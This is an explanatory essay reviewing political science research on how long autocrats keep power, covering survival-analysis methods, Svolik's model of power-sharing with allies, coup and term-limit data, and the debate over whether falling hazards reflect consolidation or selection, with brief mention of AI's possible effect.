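# Does holding power make it easier to keep? Research on autocratic survival and the effect of AI

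## How political scientists measure a ruler's hold on power

Political scientists who research autocratic survival study how long rulers in non-democracies keep office and how they lose it. McGovern (2016), in *Dictators Who Dominate*, reports that the median dictator between 1946 and 2008 lasted three and a half years. About one in ten lasted twenty years or more, and a few lasted much longer, including Muammar Qaddafi in Libya (42 years) and Fidel Castro in Cuba (50).

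Rulers who have lasted ten years are less likely to fall in the next year than rulers who have just arrived. Political scientists disagree about why. Rulers may use their time in office to make themselves harder to remove, or weak rulers may fall early, leaving mostly strong ones after a decade. The disagreement bears on the newer question of whether artificial intelligence would make autocratic rule last longer. A new technology could lower a ruler's risk by the same proportion every year, or it could let a ruler grow safer with each year in office. These two effects would change how long rulers last in different ways.

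Both debates depend on how well holding power for one year predicts holding it for twenty.

### Hazard and the survival curve

Event history analysis, also known as survival analysis, is the statistical study of how long things last. *Event History Methods* (Box-Steffensmeier and Sokhey 2010) introduces it to political scientists with the example of how long American voters take to choose a candidate, but the same method works for rulers. The survival curve, S(t), is the share of rulers still in office after t years. It starts at 100% and never rises. The hazard, h(t), is the rate at which rulers fall at time t among those who have lasted that long. It equals f(t)/S(t), where f(t) describes how exits are spread over time.

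Dividing by S(t) means that the hazard is measured only among rulers still in office. Suppose 100 rulers take office, 50 fall within three years, and 5 more fall in the fourth. Only 5% of the original group fell in year four, but the hazard for that year is 10%, because 50 rulers were still in office when it began.

Some rulers are still in office when the data end, and statisticians call these cases censored. For these rulers, only a minimum length of tenure is known. Dropping them would exclude many of the longest tenures. Event history methods instead count them as at risk of losing power until the last date in the data, without recording a loss of power.

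Duration dependence means that a ruler's hazard, the risk of losing power at a given moment, changes with the time already spent in power. It is negative when the hazard falls over time. Zorn (2000), in *Modeling Duration Dependence*, distinguishes "true" dependence, where time itself changes the risk, from "spurious" dependence, where the cases differed from the start in ways the researcher did not observe. A falling hazard in the data could reflect either.

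### A worked example

The Weibull curve is a simple formula that allows the hazard to stay flat, rise or fall. Rocke (2021), in *Parametric Survival Models*, writes it as

S(t) = exp(-(λt)^p), with hazard h(t) = λp(λt)^(p-1).

λ determines how quickly rulers fall, and p determines how the hazard changes with time in office. The hazard is constant when p = 1, falls when p is below 1, and rises when p is above 1.

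If the median tenure is 3.5 years, as in McGovern's figure, half the rulers are still in power at 3.5 years, so (3.5λ)^p equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. With p = 1, the hazard is flat and λ is about 0.198. About 13.8% of rulers then reach year 10 and 1.9% reach year 20, so a ruler who has reached year 10 has a chance of 1.9/13.8, or about 14%, of reaching year 20. A new ruler has the same chance of lasting ten years, because under a flat hazard the time already spent in power doesn't affect the chance of surviving another decade.

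With p = 0.6 and the same median, 27.2% of rulers reach year 10 and 13.9% reach year 20, so a ruler who reaches year 10 has about a 51% chance of reaching year 20. A ruler's chance of reaching year 20 is 14% on the first day in office and 19% after completing the first year. Under the flat hazard, those chances are 1.9% and 2.3%.

The two curves are illustrations, not estimates, and the value 0.6 is arbitrary, but they can be compared with the real distribution. Mean tenure is about 5 years under the flat curve and 9.7 under the falling one; McGovern reports 7.2. The share of rulers who last more than twenty years is 2% under the flat curve and 14% under the falling one; she reports about 10%. Among rulers who lasted at least a year, the median is 4.5 years under the flat curve and 6.7 under the falling one; she reports six. All three comparisons suggest that the average hazard fell with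 time in office, though less steeply than in the example, but they don't show why it fell.

The Weibull formula assumes that the hazard moves in only one direction over time, but a ruler's real risk of losing power might rise for a while and then fall. Box-Steffensmeier and Sokhey warn that different assumptions about the hazard's shape can produce markedly different results, and that social scientists seldom have enough theory to justify any particular assumption.

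### Lower risk and faster-falling risk

A level effect is a change that lowers the hazard by the same proportion at every point of a ruler's tenure. A slope effect is a change that makes the hazard fall faster with each year in power, and an advantage can be said to compound in this sense. In the Weibull formula, a level effect reduces λ and leaves p unchanged, while a slope effect reduces p.

The table applies a level effect, a halving of the hazard, to both of the curves above.

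| Curve | Median tenure | Chance of falling in year 1 | Chance of falling in year 11, if still in power | Chance of reaching year 20 from year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (p = 1) | 3.5 years | 18% | 18% | 14% |
| Flat, hazard halved | 7 years | 9% | 9% | 37% |
| Falling (p = 0.6) | 3.5 years | 28% | 7% | 51% |
| Falling, hazard halved | 11.1 years | 15% | 4% | 71% |

Halving the hazard helps new and old rulers in the same proportion. To see a slope effect, compare the flat curve with the falling one. The median tenure is identical, but the chance of falling in the first year goes up from 18% to 28%, while the chance in the eleventh year drops from 18% to 7%. (The early danger grows only because the example holds the median fixed. A slope effect in the real world need not make new rulers less safe.)

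Long tenures alone don't show whether a ruler's risk of losing power falls over time or is low throughout. If the flat hazard were cut to a third of its value, a ruler in year 10 would have a 52% chance of reaching year 20, almost the same as on the falling curve. But the chance of losing power in year 1 would be 6% with the reduced flat hazard and 28% on the falling curve. So if autocrats who acquire some technology last longer, that is evidence that it lowers their risk, but not evidence of compounding. Testing for compounding requires comparing how much the technology helps new rulers with how much it helps long-serving ones.

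Common statistical practice makes this comparison easy to skip. The Cox model, which Box-Steffensmeier and Sokhey recommend for most purposes, estimates how much each factor multiplies the hazard without specifying how the hazard changes over time. In its basic form, it assumes that each multiplier stays fixed, which amounts to assuming a level effect. Box-Steffensmeier and Sokhey advise researchers always to test that assumption. Zorn instead proposes an extended Weibull model in which a causal factor can alter the duration dependence itself, and so can have a slope effect.

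### Leaders and regimes

A regime can outlive the person at its head. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), Geddes, Wright and Frantz distinguish a regime's survival from its leader's. They define a regime as the basic formal and informal rules that determine which interests the leadership group represents and whether those interests can constrain the dictator. After Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, an officer from his inner circle, Hosni Mubarak, took over and the regime continued as before.

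The measures can give very different results for the same country, as they do for Iran. Reza Shah Pahlavi founded a monarchy in 1925, and his son succeeded him. The clerics who seized power in 1979 set up a theocracy, and two Supreme Leaders had ruled it by the time Geddes and colleagues wrote. Over that whole period, Iran had four leaders and two regimes but a single unbroken spell of autocracy.

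Scholars have often substituted one of these measures for another, which produces large errors. Geddes and colleagues found that dictators were ousted after about seven years on average, half the average duration of a regime. A study that treats each leader's fall as the end of the regime therefore understates autocratic stability by about 50%. Counting only transitions to democracy overstates the survival of autocratic regimes by about 100%, because more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy.

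The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. The political scientist Adam Przeworski and his co-authors concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. But they had measured continuous spells of autocracy, which do not end when one dictatorship replaces another. Geddes and colleagues object that such data can show only that crises fail to bring democracy.

Regime duration is harder to measure than leader tenure because researchers have to decide when the ruling group has changed. When one general overthrows another, Geddes and colleagues record only a change of leader if the successor comes from the same inner circle, but a change of regime if the leadership group changes too, for instance from officers of one ethnic group to officers of another. They consider most cases uncontroversial but say some depend on context. How long different types of regime last also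 bears on whether power outlasts the ruler.

### What the main datasets count

*Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, 2009) presents a database that lists the effective leader of every independent state from 1875 to 2004 and how each gained and lost office. The effective leader is the person who actually exercised power, so Rafael Trujillo appears as ruler of the Dominican Republic even for 1938 to 1942, when he did not formally hold the presidency. The project's web page, *Archigos. A Data Base on Leaders 1875–2004*, has a later version that runs to the end of 2015. Because Archigos includes democracies, its median time in office is only 729 days, which is not comparable to the three and a half years for dictators.

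The political scientist Milan Svolik built a dataset of leaders in dictatorships based on Archigos, and McGovern's figures come from Svolik's dataset. A republished version, *svolik_leader*, has 708 entries from 135 countries. Geddes and colleagues count regimes rather than leaders. They identify 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people, and record how each ended and how many people died in the process.

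Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Codebook*, describe a newer dataset that goes further back, covering leaders since 1789, and marks doubtful dates as uncertain. Longer records help researchers study rare events such as forty-year tenures, but they help less with questions about AI. Svolik's data end in 2008, those of Geddes and colleagues in 2010 and Archigos in 2015, all before any ruler had access to present-day AI.

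### How autocrats fell, 1946–2008

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He could establish the cause for 303 of them.

| How the ruler lost power | Number | Share of the 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders (coup) | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepping down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
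| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik uses "coup" more broadly than newspapers do, to mean any forced removal by an insider, civilian or military. Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 therefore counts as a coup, as does the army officers' removal of Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966. Coups still predominate when Svolik excludes rulers who lasted less than a year.

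The count leaves out natural deaths and exits that followed a constitutional procedure, such as an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. Svolik wanted cases in which the ruler most plausibly left against his will. The omission is substantial, since his file has more than twice as many entries as forced exits. It also affects the longest-serving rulers. Svolik argues that "established" autocrats, whose allies can no longer credibly threaten them, mostly leave office for reasons unconnected with those allies. Stalin, for example, died of a stroke and so does not appear in the table.

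It is often useful to estimate a separate hazard for each way of losing office, an approach known as competing risks. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, found that international conflict barely changed a leader's hazard of regular removal but significantly changed the hazard of irregular removal, for instance by coup. A single overall hazard would have hidden this difference. The manner of removal matters to rulers because about 8% of the leaders who left in a regular manner suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly.

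Svolik's shares give a rough idea of how much a ruler could gain by eliminating one way of losing office. Suppose these five are the only ways, and the flat curve applies, so a ruler has a 14% chance of getting from year 10 to year 20. Eliminating popular uprisings would raise that chance to 17%, and eliminating public pressure to democratise as well would raise it to 21%. Eliminating only coups would raise it to 53%.

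The calculation assumes that the causes are independent, but often they are not. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse a hostile crowd in Bucharest. Protests then spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest. Svolik presents this as the typical overthrow by the masses, yet the uprising succeeded because armed insiders stopped obeying. A ruler whose soldiers would never refuse an order would have less to fear from both crowds and generals.

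## The case that time in power makes rulers safer

The political scientists Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle supplied the classic evidence for this view in *A Proportional Hazard Model of Leadership Duration* (1992). They studied 2,256 leaders in 167 countries and found that a leader's risk of losing power fell throughout their tenure. When they controlled for other factors, the risk was significantly lower in the second decade than in the first. This matters because a fall confined to the first few months might mean only that some leaders never took proper control of the state.

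That sample includes democratic leaders, who face free elections, but the pattern is similar for autocrats alone. McGovern's data run to 2014 and cover 149 autocrats who took office in 1990 or later. Forty of them (27%) left within a year. Half of the other 109 stayed for at least 6.4 years, which implies an average risk of leaving of no more than about 12% a year after the first year. The risk kept falling until about year 14 and then rose, probably because the rulers were getting old. Four of the seven who left after 14 years or more did so because of ill health or natural death, compared with four of 106 shorter-serving rulers.

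Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, gives figures for longer tenures, comparing leaders brought to power by a coup with leaders who carried out a self-coup, in which a sitting leader extends their term by unconstitutional means. Zhu counts tenure from the coup or self-coup and excludes leaders who lasted less than six months after it.

| Years since the coup or self-coup | Coup-installed leaders still in office | As a share of those in office five years earlier | Self-coup leaders still in office | As a share of those in office five years earlier |
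|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 154 | – | 60 | – |
| 5 | 61 | 40% | 41 | 68% |
| 10 | 32 | 52% | 19 | 46% |
| 15 | 19 | 59% | 11 | 58% |
| 20 | 14 | 74% | 9 | 82% |

Leaders whose records end while they are still in office drop out of these counts, so the true survival rates are somewhat higher. Coup-installed leaders who began a five-year period in office were more likely to last through it than those who began the period before. Of all coup-installed leaders, 21% were still in office after ten years, and 44% of those were still there after twenty.

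A decline in rulers' average risk of losing power over their time in office is not enough to establish this view, because the average would also fall if weak rulers simply left first. Supporters also have to explain how holding office makes the same ruler harder to remove.

### How a ruler escapes the allies' control

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik 2009) offers the most developed explanation. Its model has two players, a dictator and a ruling coalition of allies who keep the dictator in office. They agree to share power, but no court or electorate can enforce the agreement. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that such a bargain lasts only while the allies can credibly threaten a rebellion. The dictator also knows more about the government than the allies do, and can understate how much there is to share.

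A dictator might take slightly more power than the bargain allows, for instance by giving a loyalist a post that an ally used to control. The allies can't be sure this is a power grab, because the appointment might be routine. They could respond with a coup, but coups are dangerous and might fail, so it makes no sense to attempt one at every suspicion. If they let the appointment pass, they have one fewer post from which to threaten the dictator next time, so the dictator can take a little more power at lower risk.

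Losing power hurts the allies more than losing money would. McGovern explains that an ally whom the dictator underpays loses income for that period, but an ally who loses power also loses the means of enforcing future payments. This is why the dictator's advantage compounds in Svolik's account. Each successful power grab makes the next one easier, which is a slope effect as well as a level effect.

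A simplified version of the allies' calculation (not Svolik's own equations) shows where the threat gives out. Let G be what the allies gain from a successful coup, L what they lose from a failed one, and p the probability of success. A coup is worth attempting only if

pG > (1 - p)L.

If failure means execution, L might be three times as large as G, and the allies will then act only if p is above 75%. Suppose a new dictator faces a coup that would succeed 90% of the time, and each power grab reduces that figure by five percentage points. After four grabs it is 70%, and the allies will no longer act, even though a coup would probably succeed. A ruler can therefore be safe from a coup without being stronger than all the allies combined, as long as the risk of failure is high enough to deter them.

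McGovern points out that allies who plot against the ruler must also find one another, agree on a replacement and trust each other to carry out the plan, without the ruler noticing. People who dislike the ruler have good reason to hide it until the ruler is clearly on the way out, so nobody knows how many others would join. Meanwhile, the ruler can build new alliances openly.

Svolik calls a ruler who gets past this point an established autocrat, and one who hasn't a contested autocrat. The model allows a contested autocrat to become established, but few are likely to, because the early grabs are the most dangerous, when the allies are still strong. In an invented example, 100 identical dictators each need to make five grabs, and the chance of a successful coup falls from 50% at the first grab to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% at the later ones. Fifty survive the first grab, 30 the second, 21 the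 third, 17 the fourth and 15 the fifth. A new dictator therefore has a 15% chance of becoming established, while one who has already survived three grabs has a 72% chance. All 100 started out equally strong, so the example illustrates the central claim that the survivors became safer because of what they did in office.

A dictator could avoid the danger by never grabbing power, but would then remain dependent on the allies. In McGovern's summary of the model, such a leader stays in office until the allies believe, rightly or wrongly, that the leader is incompetent or untrustworthy. An honest ruler can therefore fall if the allies mistake losses from a bad harvest for theft.

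*And Then There Was One!* (Svolik 2012) describes how Joseph Stalin rose from a fairly obscure position in the Soviet leadership to rule alone. He first defeated the Communist Party's left wing under Leon Trotsky, with the support of Nikolai Bukharin, who led the right wing. Stalin then turned on Bukharin and defeated the right wing too. By then, the left-wing leaders no longer had the power to help Bukharin. Stalin went on to eliminate many of the old revolutionaries and stayed in power until his death in 1953.

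Stalin's case also illustrates how rare this outcome is. Svolik quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who divides Soviet history into periods of oligarchy and dictatorship and finds dictatorship only under Stalin. Later Soviet leaders inherited much the same party and security services, yet Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him eleven years after Stalin died.

### Loyalty that grows with time

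Allies might also become more loyal to a ruler the longer they serve. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, model a leader who doesn't know at first which supporters to trust. The leader needs a winning coalition, drawn from a larger pool of eligible people. In each period the leader identifies some members they dislike or distrust and replaces them from the pool. As fewer unsuitable members remain, the leader replaces fewer people, and those who are left grow more confident of keeping their places, so they have more to lose from a change of leader.

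The effect can be large. Suppose W is a fifth of S, which in this model means that a fifth of the initial supporters suit the leader. If the leader detects half of the unsuitable members each year and replaces them at random, a supporter's chance of keeping their place is 60% in the first year. It rises to about 86% after ten years and 95% after twenty. (The detection rate is an invented figure.)

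Valenzuela Correa and Smith expect this to help autocrats much more than democrats. An autocrat with a small coalition can reward its members with private benefits, such as money or privileges, so a secure place in the coalition is valuable. A democratic leader has too many supporters to give each of them much, and relies on public goods that everyone would still receive under a different leader.

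In Svolik's model, a new ruler who replaces an ally risks a coup, so trying to become safe is itself dangerous. Valenzuela Correa and Smith's leader can replace people without provoking them, and gradually becomes safer without repeatedly risking a coup.

Valenzuela Correa and Smith's evidence is indirect. Leaders who feel secure should be more willing to risk an international conflict, so they examined militarised disputes involving 178 countries between 1840 and 2014. New autocrats and new democratic leaders were about equally unlikely to get involved in one. With more time in office, autocrats became more likely to get involved and democrats slightly less likely. The pattern was clearest for disputes that the leaders started themselves. They give the example of Saddam Hussein, who invaded Kuwait after about ten years in power, lost the war and remained in office because his core supporters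 stayed loyal. This pattern would appear if autocrats become safer with time, but also if the autocrats who lasted had been unusually secure or aggressive from the beginning.

### Testing Svolik's model

Svolik's theory is about the balance of power between a ruler and the ruler's allies, which is very hard to measure. According to McGovern, Svolik used time in office as a substitute, reasoning that a ruler who has lasted long enough has probably accumulated power. He found that the hazard fell with time, as the theory predicts, and that coups made up a smaller share of exits. They accounted for 78% of exits in years 1 to 5, 74% in years 6 to 10, 52% in years 11 to 15, and 12% among rulers who left after 25 to 30 years.

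The decline in coups is more informative than the overall hazard because the theory is specifically about allies. But this decline is in coups' share of exits, which would fall even if the risk of a coup never changed, because older rulers die more often.

A rough calculation suggests that ageing can't account for all of the decline in coups' share of exits. For each coup, there were about 0.28 exits of other kinds in years 1 to 5 and about 7.3 in years 25 to 30, or 26 times as many. Adult death rates double roughly every eight years, so a ruler's annual risk of dying would rise about eightfold between the two periods. If the other non-coup risks didn't rise faster than that, the risk of a coup must have fallen by at least two-thirds. The 12% figure is imprecise because few rulers last 25 years, but a modest correction probably wouldn't eliminate a decline of this size.

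McGovern nevertheless considers this a poor test of the theory. She objects that it comes close to using length of tenure to explain length of tenure, and that it doesn't connect a ruler's safety to any particular grab for power. Her objections seem right. The test confirms that long-serving rulers face fewer successful coups, but a group of rulers whose allies were weak from the start would produce the same figures. McGovern instead measures purges directly, which provides evidence on whether coup-proofing works.

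Time in office may also be a crude measure of accumulated power. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin (2023) argue in *The Rush to Personalize* that dictators often concentrate power in sudden jumps after a failed coup, which reveals their enemies and gives the dictators a motive and an opportunity to act against them. If so, two rulers with ten years in office could hold very different amounts of power if only one had survived a coup attempt. The hazard would fall over time because longer-serving rulers are more likely to have survived one, and a ruler who spent a quiet decade sharing power might be no safer than at the start.

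### Most rulers never benefit

Even if this view is correct, holding power doesn't reliably make it easier to keep, because most rulers lose it too soon to benefit. McGovern found that 73% of post-1990 autocrats reached the end of their first year. Among Zhu's coup-installed leaders, about 40% were still in office after five years and 21% after ten. In the larger dataset of dictators from 1946 to 2008, the median tenure was three and a half years, and about 10% of rulers reached year 20.

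These figures come from different groups of leaders, so they don't form a single life table. Zhu's group leaves out leaders who fell within six months, so its survival rates are higher than those of all new coup leaders. In the 1946–2008 data, half of the dictators who lasted at least a year reached year six. If first-year losses were similar to those after 1990, about 37% of all new dictators reached year six, which is close to Zhu's five-year figure.

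McGovern's post-1990 group also shows how much a few long-serving rulers affect the averages. The median tenure was 4.4 years for the whole group, including rulers still in power in 2014, but just under two years for those who had already left.

This may be why autocrats seem more durable than they usually are. Dictators in the 1946–2008 data lasted 7.2 years on average, so the tenth who lasted twenty years or more must account for at least 28% of all the time dictators spent in power. The half who lasted less than three and a half years account for less than a quarter. Anyone looking at the world at a given moment will mostly see rulers with long tenures and miss the many who ruled briefly.

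A ruler's prospects depend greatly on how long they have already held power. The typical leader who takes power in a coup is likely to be gone within five years, but one who is still in office after a decade has close to an even chance of lasting another ten years.

### Leaders who remove term limits

Abolishing term limits is a more concrete example of using power to keep power, since it should make it easier for a president to stay in office. Maboudi, Nadi and Eisenstadt (2021), in *Render unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer*, examined this with data on 3,409 leaders between 1875 and 2015, although gaps in the data reduced their main analysis to 1,044. They included democratic leaders because some rulers win free elections and then dismantle the constraints on their power.

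They found that removing term limits was associated with a 42% lower risk of losing office at any given time (a hazard ratio of 0.58). Their abstract describes this as a stay in office more than 40% longer, but if the risk were constant over time, a 42% reduction would make the average stay about 72% longer.

The raw difference is even larger. Leaders who changed their constitutions without removing term limits lasted about two years on average, while those who removed them lasted about ten. But a leader has to survive long enough to change the constitution, and the analysis doesn't account for this because it assigns each leader a single value for their whole tenure. Abdelaziz Bouteflika, who ruled Algeria for twenty years and removed the limit partway through, is treated as having removed it from his first day in office. The years he survived before the change therefore count as evidence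 that the change helped him survive.

This problem alone could produce a gap as large as the one Maboudi and colleagues report. Suppose rulers face the flat hazard with a median tenure of three and a half years, and every ruler who reaches year five abolishes term limits, with no effect on the risk of falling. Those who abolish the limits will last ten years on average, because they have already served five and can expect another five. The others will average 2.1 years. The close match with the real figures depends on choosing year five, and the comparison groups aren't identical, but a fivefold difference can clearly arise even if removing term limits has no effect. Researchers can avoid the problem by counting leaders as having removed the limits only from the date they did so.

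Maboudi and colleagues also acknowledge that only strong leaders may be able to change the constitution. Svolik's model suggests this is likely. Most grabs for power are hard for allies to interpret, but abolishing a term limit is public and unmistakable. Announcing an intention to stay would be a serious risk for a ruler whose allies could still organise a coup, so the sensible time to try is after they have become too weak to object.

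They tried to control for strength in several ways, but concede that none of their measures is ideal. For example, they classify leaders as contested if a coup, civil war or assassination ended their rule. But how a leader fell, perhaps many years after the constitutional change, is weak evidence of how strong the leader was when making it. They also found that leaders who waited longer before changing the constitution had a lower risk of removal. But a leader who acts in year 12 must already have survived for 12 years, so this finding has the same timing problem as the main result.

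Failed attempts to remove term limits can distort the comparison too. In Honduras in 2009, the army deposed President Manuel Zelaya while he was pursuing a referendum that his opponents saw as a step towards ending the ban on re-election. Leaders who are ousted before they remove a limit aren't counted among those who removed one, so the data leave out some of the risk of trying.

The results also vary by type of regime. Altering term limits, a broader category that includes rewording them, was associated with less than half the usual risk of removal in regimes dominated by a party. In military regimes it was associated with almost three times the usual risk, and in regimes built around one person there was no significant difference in risk. The timing problem should make constitutional change look protective in every type of regime, so it should not account for the higher risk in military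 regimes. That result suggests that an open grab for power is dangerous when a ruler's closest allies command troops, as Svolik's model would predict.

### Leaders who carry out self-coups

Zhu's comparison avoids part of the timing problem because it counts only the years after the self-coup. Self-coup leaders still appeared to do better, lasting 9.4 years on average after the event, compared with 6.6 years for leaders installed by coups. But the difference was no longer statistically significant once Zhu controlled for regime type and other conditions. Leaders of military and personalist regimes faced a higher risk than leaders of dominant-party regimes, regardless of how they had obtained or extended their power.

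The counts in the table above show that self-coup leaders had an advantage mainly in the first five years, when 68% of them survived, compared with 40% of coup-installed leaders. They did slightly worse than coup-installed leaders in the next five years, and the two groups had similar chances over the decade after that. This is roughly what we would expect if time in power protects rulers, because a leader who carries out a self-coup has already governed through some of the dangerous early period, while a leader installed by a coup is only beginning it. But a leader who was always strong would also be likely to get through that period, and the numbers are too small to distinguish between these explanations.

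Zhu's classification also makes the comparison less clear. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali took power in Tunisia in a coup in 1987 and removed presidential term limits in 2002. Zhu counts him only as a coup-installed leader. This avoids placing anyone in both groups, but it means the coup-installed group includes a long tenure that a self-coup may have helped extend.

If rulers steadily accumulated power, one might also expect long-serving rulers to attempt self-coups more often. Zhu found no such relationship across 9,434 country-years. This is weak evidence against the theory, because a leader does not need to break the rules until a constitutional term is about to end, and that date depends more on the constitution than on the leader's strength. Institutions seemed to matter more than time in office. The odds of an attempt were about twice as high in personalist regimes as in dominant-party regimes,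 and nearly five times as high in presidential democracies.

Zhu identified 83 attempted self-coups between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 (77%) succeeded. Leaders choose whether and when to attempt a self-coup, and the high success rate suggests that many waited until they expected to win. The strength that made them willing to try may explain their later survival in office as much as the extra power they gained.

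## The case that long-lasting rulers were strong from the start

Among rulers still in office, the average risk of losing power can decline over time even if no ruler becomes safer. Suppose 100 rulers take office on the same day. Fifty are weak and have a 40% chance of losing power each year. The other fifty are strong and have a 5% chance. Each ruler's chance stays the same from year to year.

| Years completed | Weak rulers left | Strong rulers left | Weak rulers as a share of those left | Group's chance of falling in the next year |
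|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 47.5 | 39% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 10.8 | 42.9 | 20% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 3.9 | 38.7 | 9% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 29.9 | 1% | 5.3% |

The group's hazard falls because the weak rulers leave. An observer who couldn't tell the two types apart would be right to give a long-serving ruler better odds than a new one of staying in power for another ten years. A new ruler has a 30% chance of lasting ten years, while one who has already lasted ten has a 59% chance of lasting another ten. But the observer would be wrong to think that the first decade in power had caused the difference.

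Bienen and van de Walle, whose study supplied the classic evidence of a falling hazard, acknowledged that they could not rule out this explanation.

### Why the tenure figures fit both explanations

Now suppose that all 100 rulers are identical, and that each one's risk of falling drops from 22.5% at first to 8.2% after five years and 5.3% after ten, as in the last column of the table. As many rulers would fall each year as before, with about 30 left after a decade. The tenure figures would therefore be the same, even though each ruler in this version becomes safer.

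Economists face the same problem with unemployment, because the long-term unemployed find jobs at a lower rate. *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity* (2023) explains that observed exit rates cannot show whether workers differ but each has a constant chance of finding a job, or whether workers are identical and their chances decline over time. Data on more rulers' tenures would not help, because both explanations can produce the same exit rates.

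Other kinds of information can help, especially about conditions that change while a ruler is in office. *The Informativeness of Estimation Moments* (2019) works through a statistical example in which factors that change over time help to estimate duration dependence, while a fixed factor does not. Suppose that a temporary crisis in the third year doubles every ruler's risk, to 80% for the weak and 10% for the strong. Many more weak rulers fall that year, so the hazard in the fourth year is 7.9% instead of 12%. If the rulers were identical and only time protected them, the fourth-year hazard would be 12% with or without the crisis.

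This test has a weakness of its own when applied to rulers, because a crisis might also strengthen those who survive it, as Timoneda and colleagues argue failed coups do. A low risk of losing power afterwards would then be evidence of consolidation rather than selection.

### How researchers try to separate the two

The usual correction is a frailty term, a number that represents everything about a ruler's vulnerability that the researcher has not measured. The economist Tony Lancaster introduced a version of it in 1979. In its common form,

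hazard = v × h₀(t) × exp(xβ),

where x stands for measured factors such as income or age, h₀(t) is how the hazard changes with time for a typical ruler, and v is the frailty. A ruler with v = 2 faces twice the typical risk throughout. The researcher can't observe v for any individual, so they assume how it is spread across rulers and estimate the size of that spread along with h₀(t). Leaving the term out biases the results towards a falling hazard, as *Hysteresis and Duration Dependence of Financial Crises in the US* (2016) notes.

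The differences between rulers don't need to be as extreme as in the table. If v follows a gamma distribution (a common choice) with a mean of 1 and a variance of θ, and each ruler's own hazard is constant, the group's hazard at time t is

λ / (1 + θλt),

where λ is the average hazard at the start. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2014), in *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, estimate that African leaders faced a risk of about 17% in their first year and about half that once they had lasted ten. A θ of roughly 0.6 would produce that decline without any leader becoming safer. About one new leader in ten would then face at least twice the average risk, and about one in ten would face less than a quarter of it. Differences of that size between the rulers of different countries, or between a popular general and a compromise candidate, seem quite plausible.

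A frailty correction can eliminate an apparent fall in the chance of an event over time. *The Composition of Wage Differentials between Migrants and Natives* (2013) fitted a Weibull curve to spells of unemployment and obtained a shape parameter p of about 0.80, which implies that the chance of finding work falls the longer someone is unemployed. With a frailty term added, p rose to about 0.98, and the study concluded that the chance was constant. It had appeared to fall because the more employable people found jobs first.

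However, the correction assumes that each ruler's frailty is fixed from the first day, that it multiplies the risk by the same amount every year, and usually that it is unrelated to the measured factors. None of these assumptions is obviously true of rulers. The estimate of h₀(t) can also change with the assumption about how frailty is distributed among rulers. Researchers can reduce the problem a little with shared frailty, which gives all the rulers of a country the same v, so they can estimate it from several rulers' records. But this leaves out differences between rulers of the same country.

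A split-population model makes a sharper division, between cases that are at risk and cases that are effectively immune. If a share π of the population is at risk, the survival curve is

S(t) = (1 - π) + πS₁(t),

where S₁(t) is the curve for those at risk. The group's hazard eventually falls towards zero because only the immune are left. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, used this approach to forecast coups, successful revolts and other removals that break a country's rules. They had 45 such events in up to 168 countries between March 2001 and March 2014. Slow-moving conditions such as wealth and regime type helped to determine whether a country was at risk at all, and faster-moving ones such as protests helped to determine when an event would happen. As they remark, nobody sensible expects a military coup in Sweden, whereas one in Egypt would be no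 great surprise.

A ruler who has not yet fallen may be immune or may have been lucky, and the tenure record alone can't show which. The model has to separate the two using the measured conditions and an assumed shape for S₁(t). Beger and colleagues also measured time since a country's last irregular change of leader, not since the current ruler took office. Their work supports the idea that some governments are far safer than others from the outset, but it doesn't test whether a ruler's own risk falls over time in office.

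In work on how long dictators last, Escriba Folch criticises earlier research for not separating types of ruler or ways of losing power. Competing-risks models separate the ways of losing power, but they usually assume that the causes are independent once measured factors are taken into account. They also don't remove selection effects. Rulers who are especially vulnerable to coups will still fall to them first, so the coup hazard among the remaining rulers can decline even if no ruler becomes safer from coups.

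### Whether the fall survives in data on rulers

The selection argument assumes that rulers differ from the start in ways that affect how long they last, and they clearly do. Yu and Jong-A-Pin (2016), in *Political leader survival*, model leaders who vary in economic and military competence. Leaders who are good at one tend to be worse at the other, partly because years in the army leave less time for education. The model predicts that a small ruling group facing a possible revolution will prefer a leader with military skill, even at some cost to the economy, because a revolution would end the group's privileges. Yu and Jong-A-Pin tested this prediction on more than a thousand leaders between 1875 and 2004, using proxies for the two kinds of competence, and their results support it. Leaders largely acquire these skills before taking office, so this is good evidence for the selection argument's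 assumption, but it doesn't show how much of the decline in rulers' risk of losing power over time is due to selection.

One way to test this is to control for measured differences between rulers and see how much of the fall in hazard remains. Brausmann and Grieg (2023), in *Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators*, studied 527 autocrats, with data going back to the nineteenth century. They counted only coups, assassinations and revolutions from within the country as failures. With a Weibull curve and almost no controls, they estimated p at 0.635, which implies that the hazard is about 57% lower in year ten than in year one. Adding controls for income, growth, natural resources, the ruler's age on taking office, the usual tenure of previous leaders and several other factors raised p only to 0.658. When they also controlled for oil exploration, using data that covered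 only 273 leaders, p rose to 0.728, which still implies a hazard about 47% lower in year ten than in year one.

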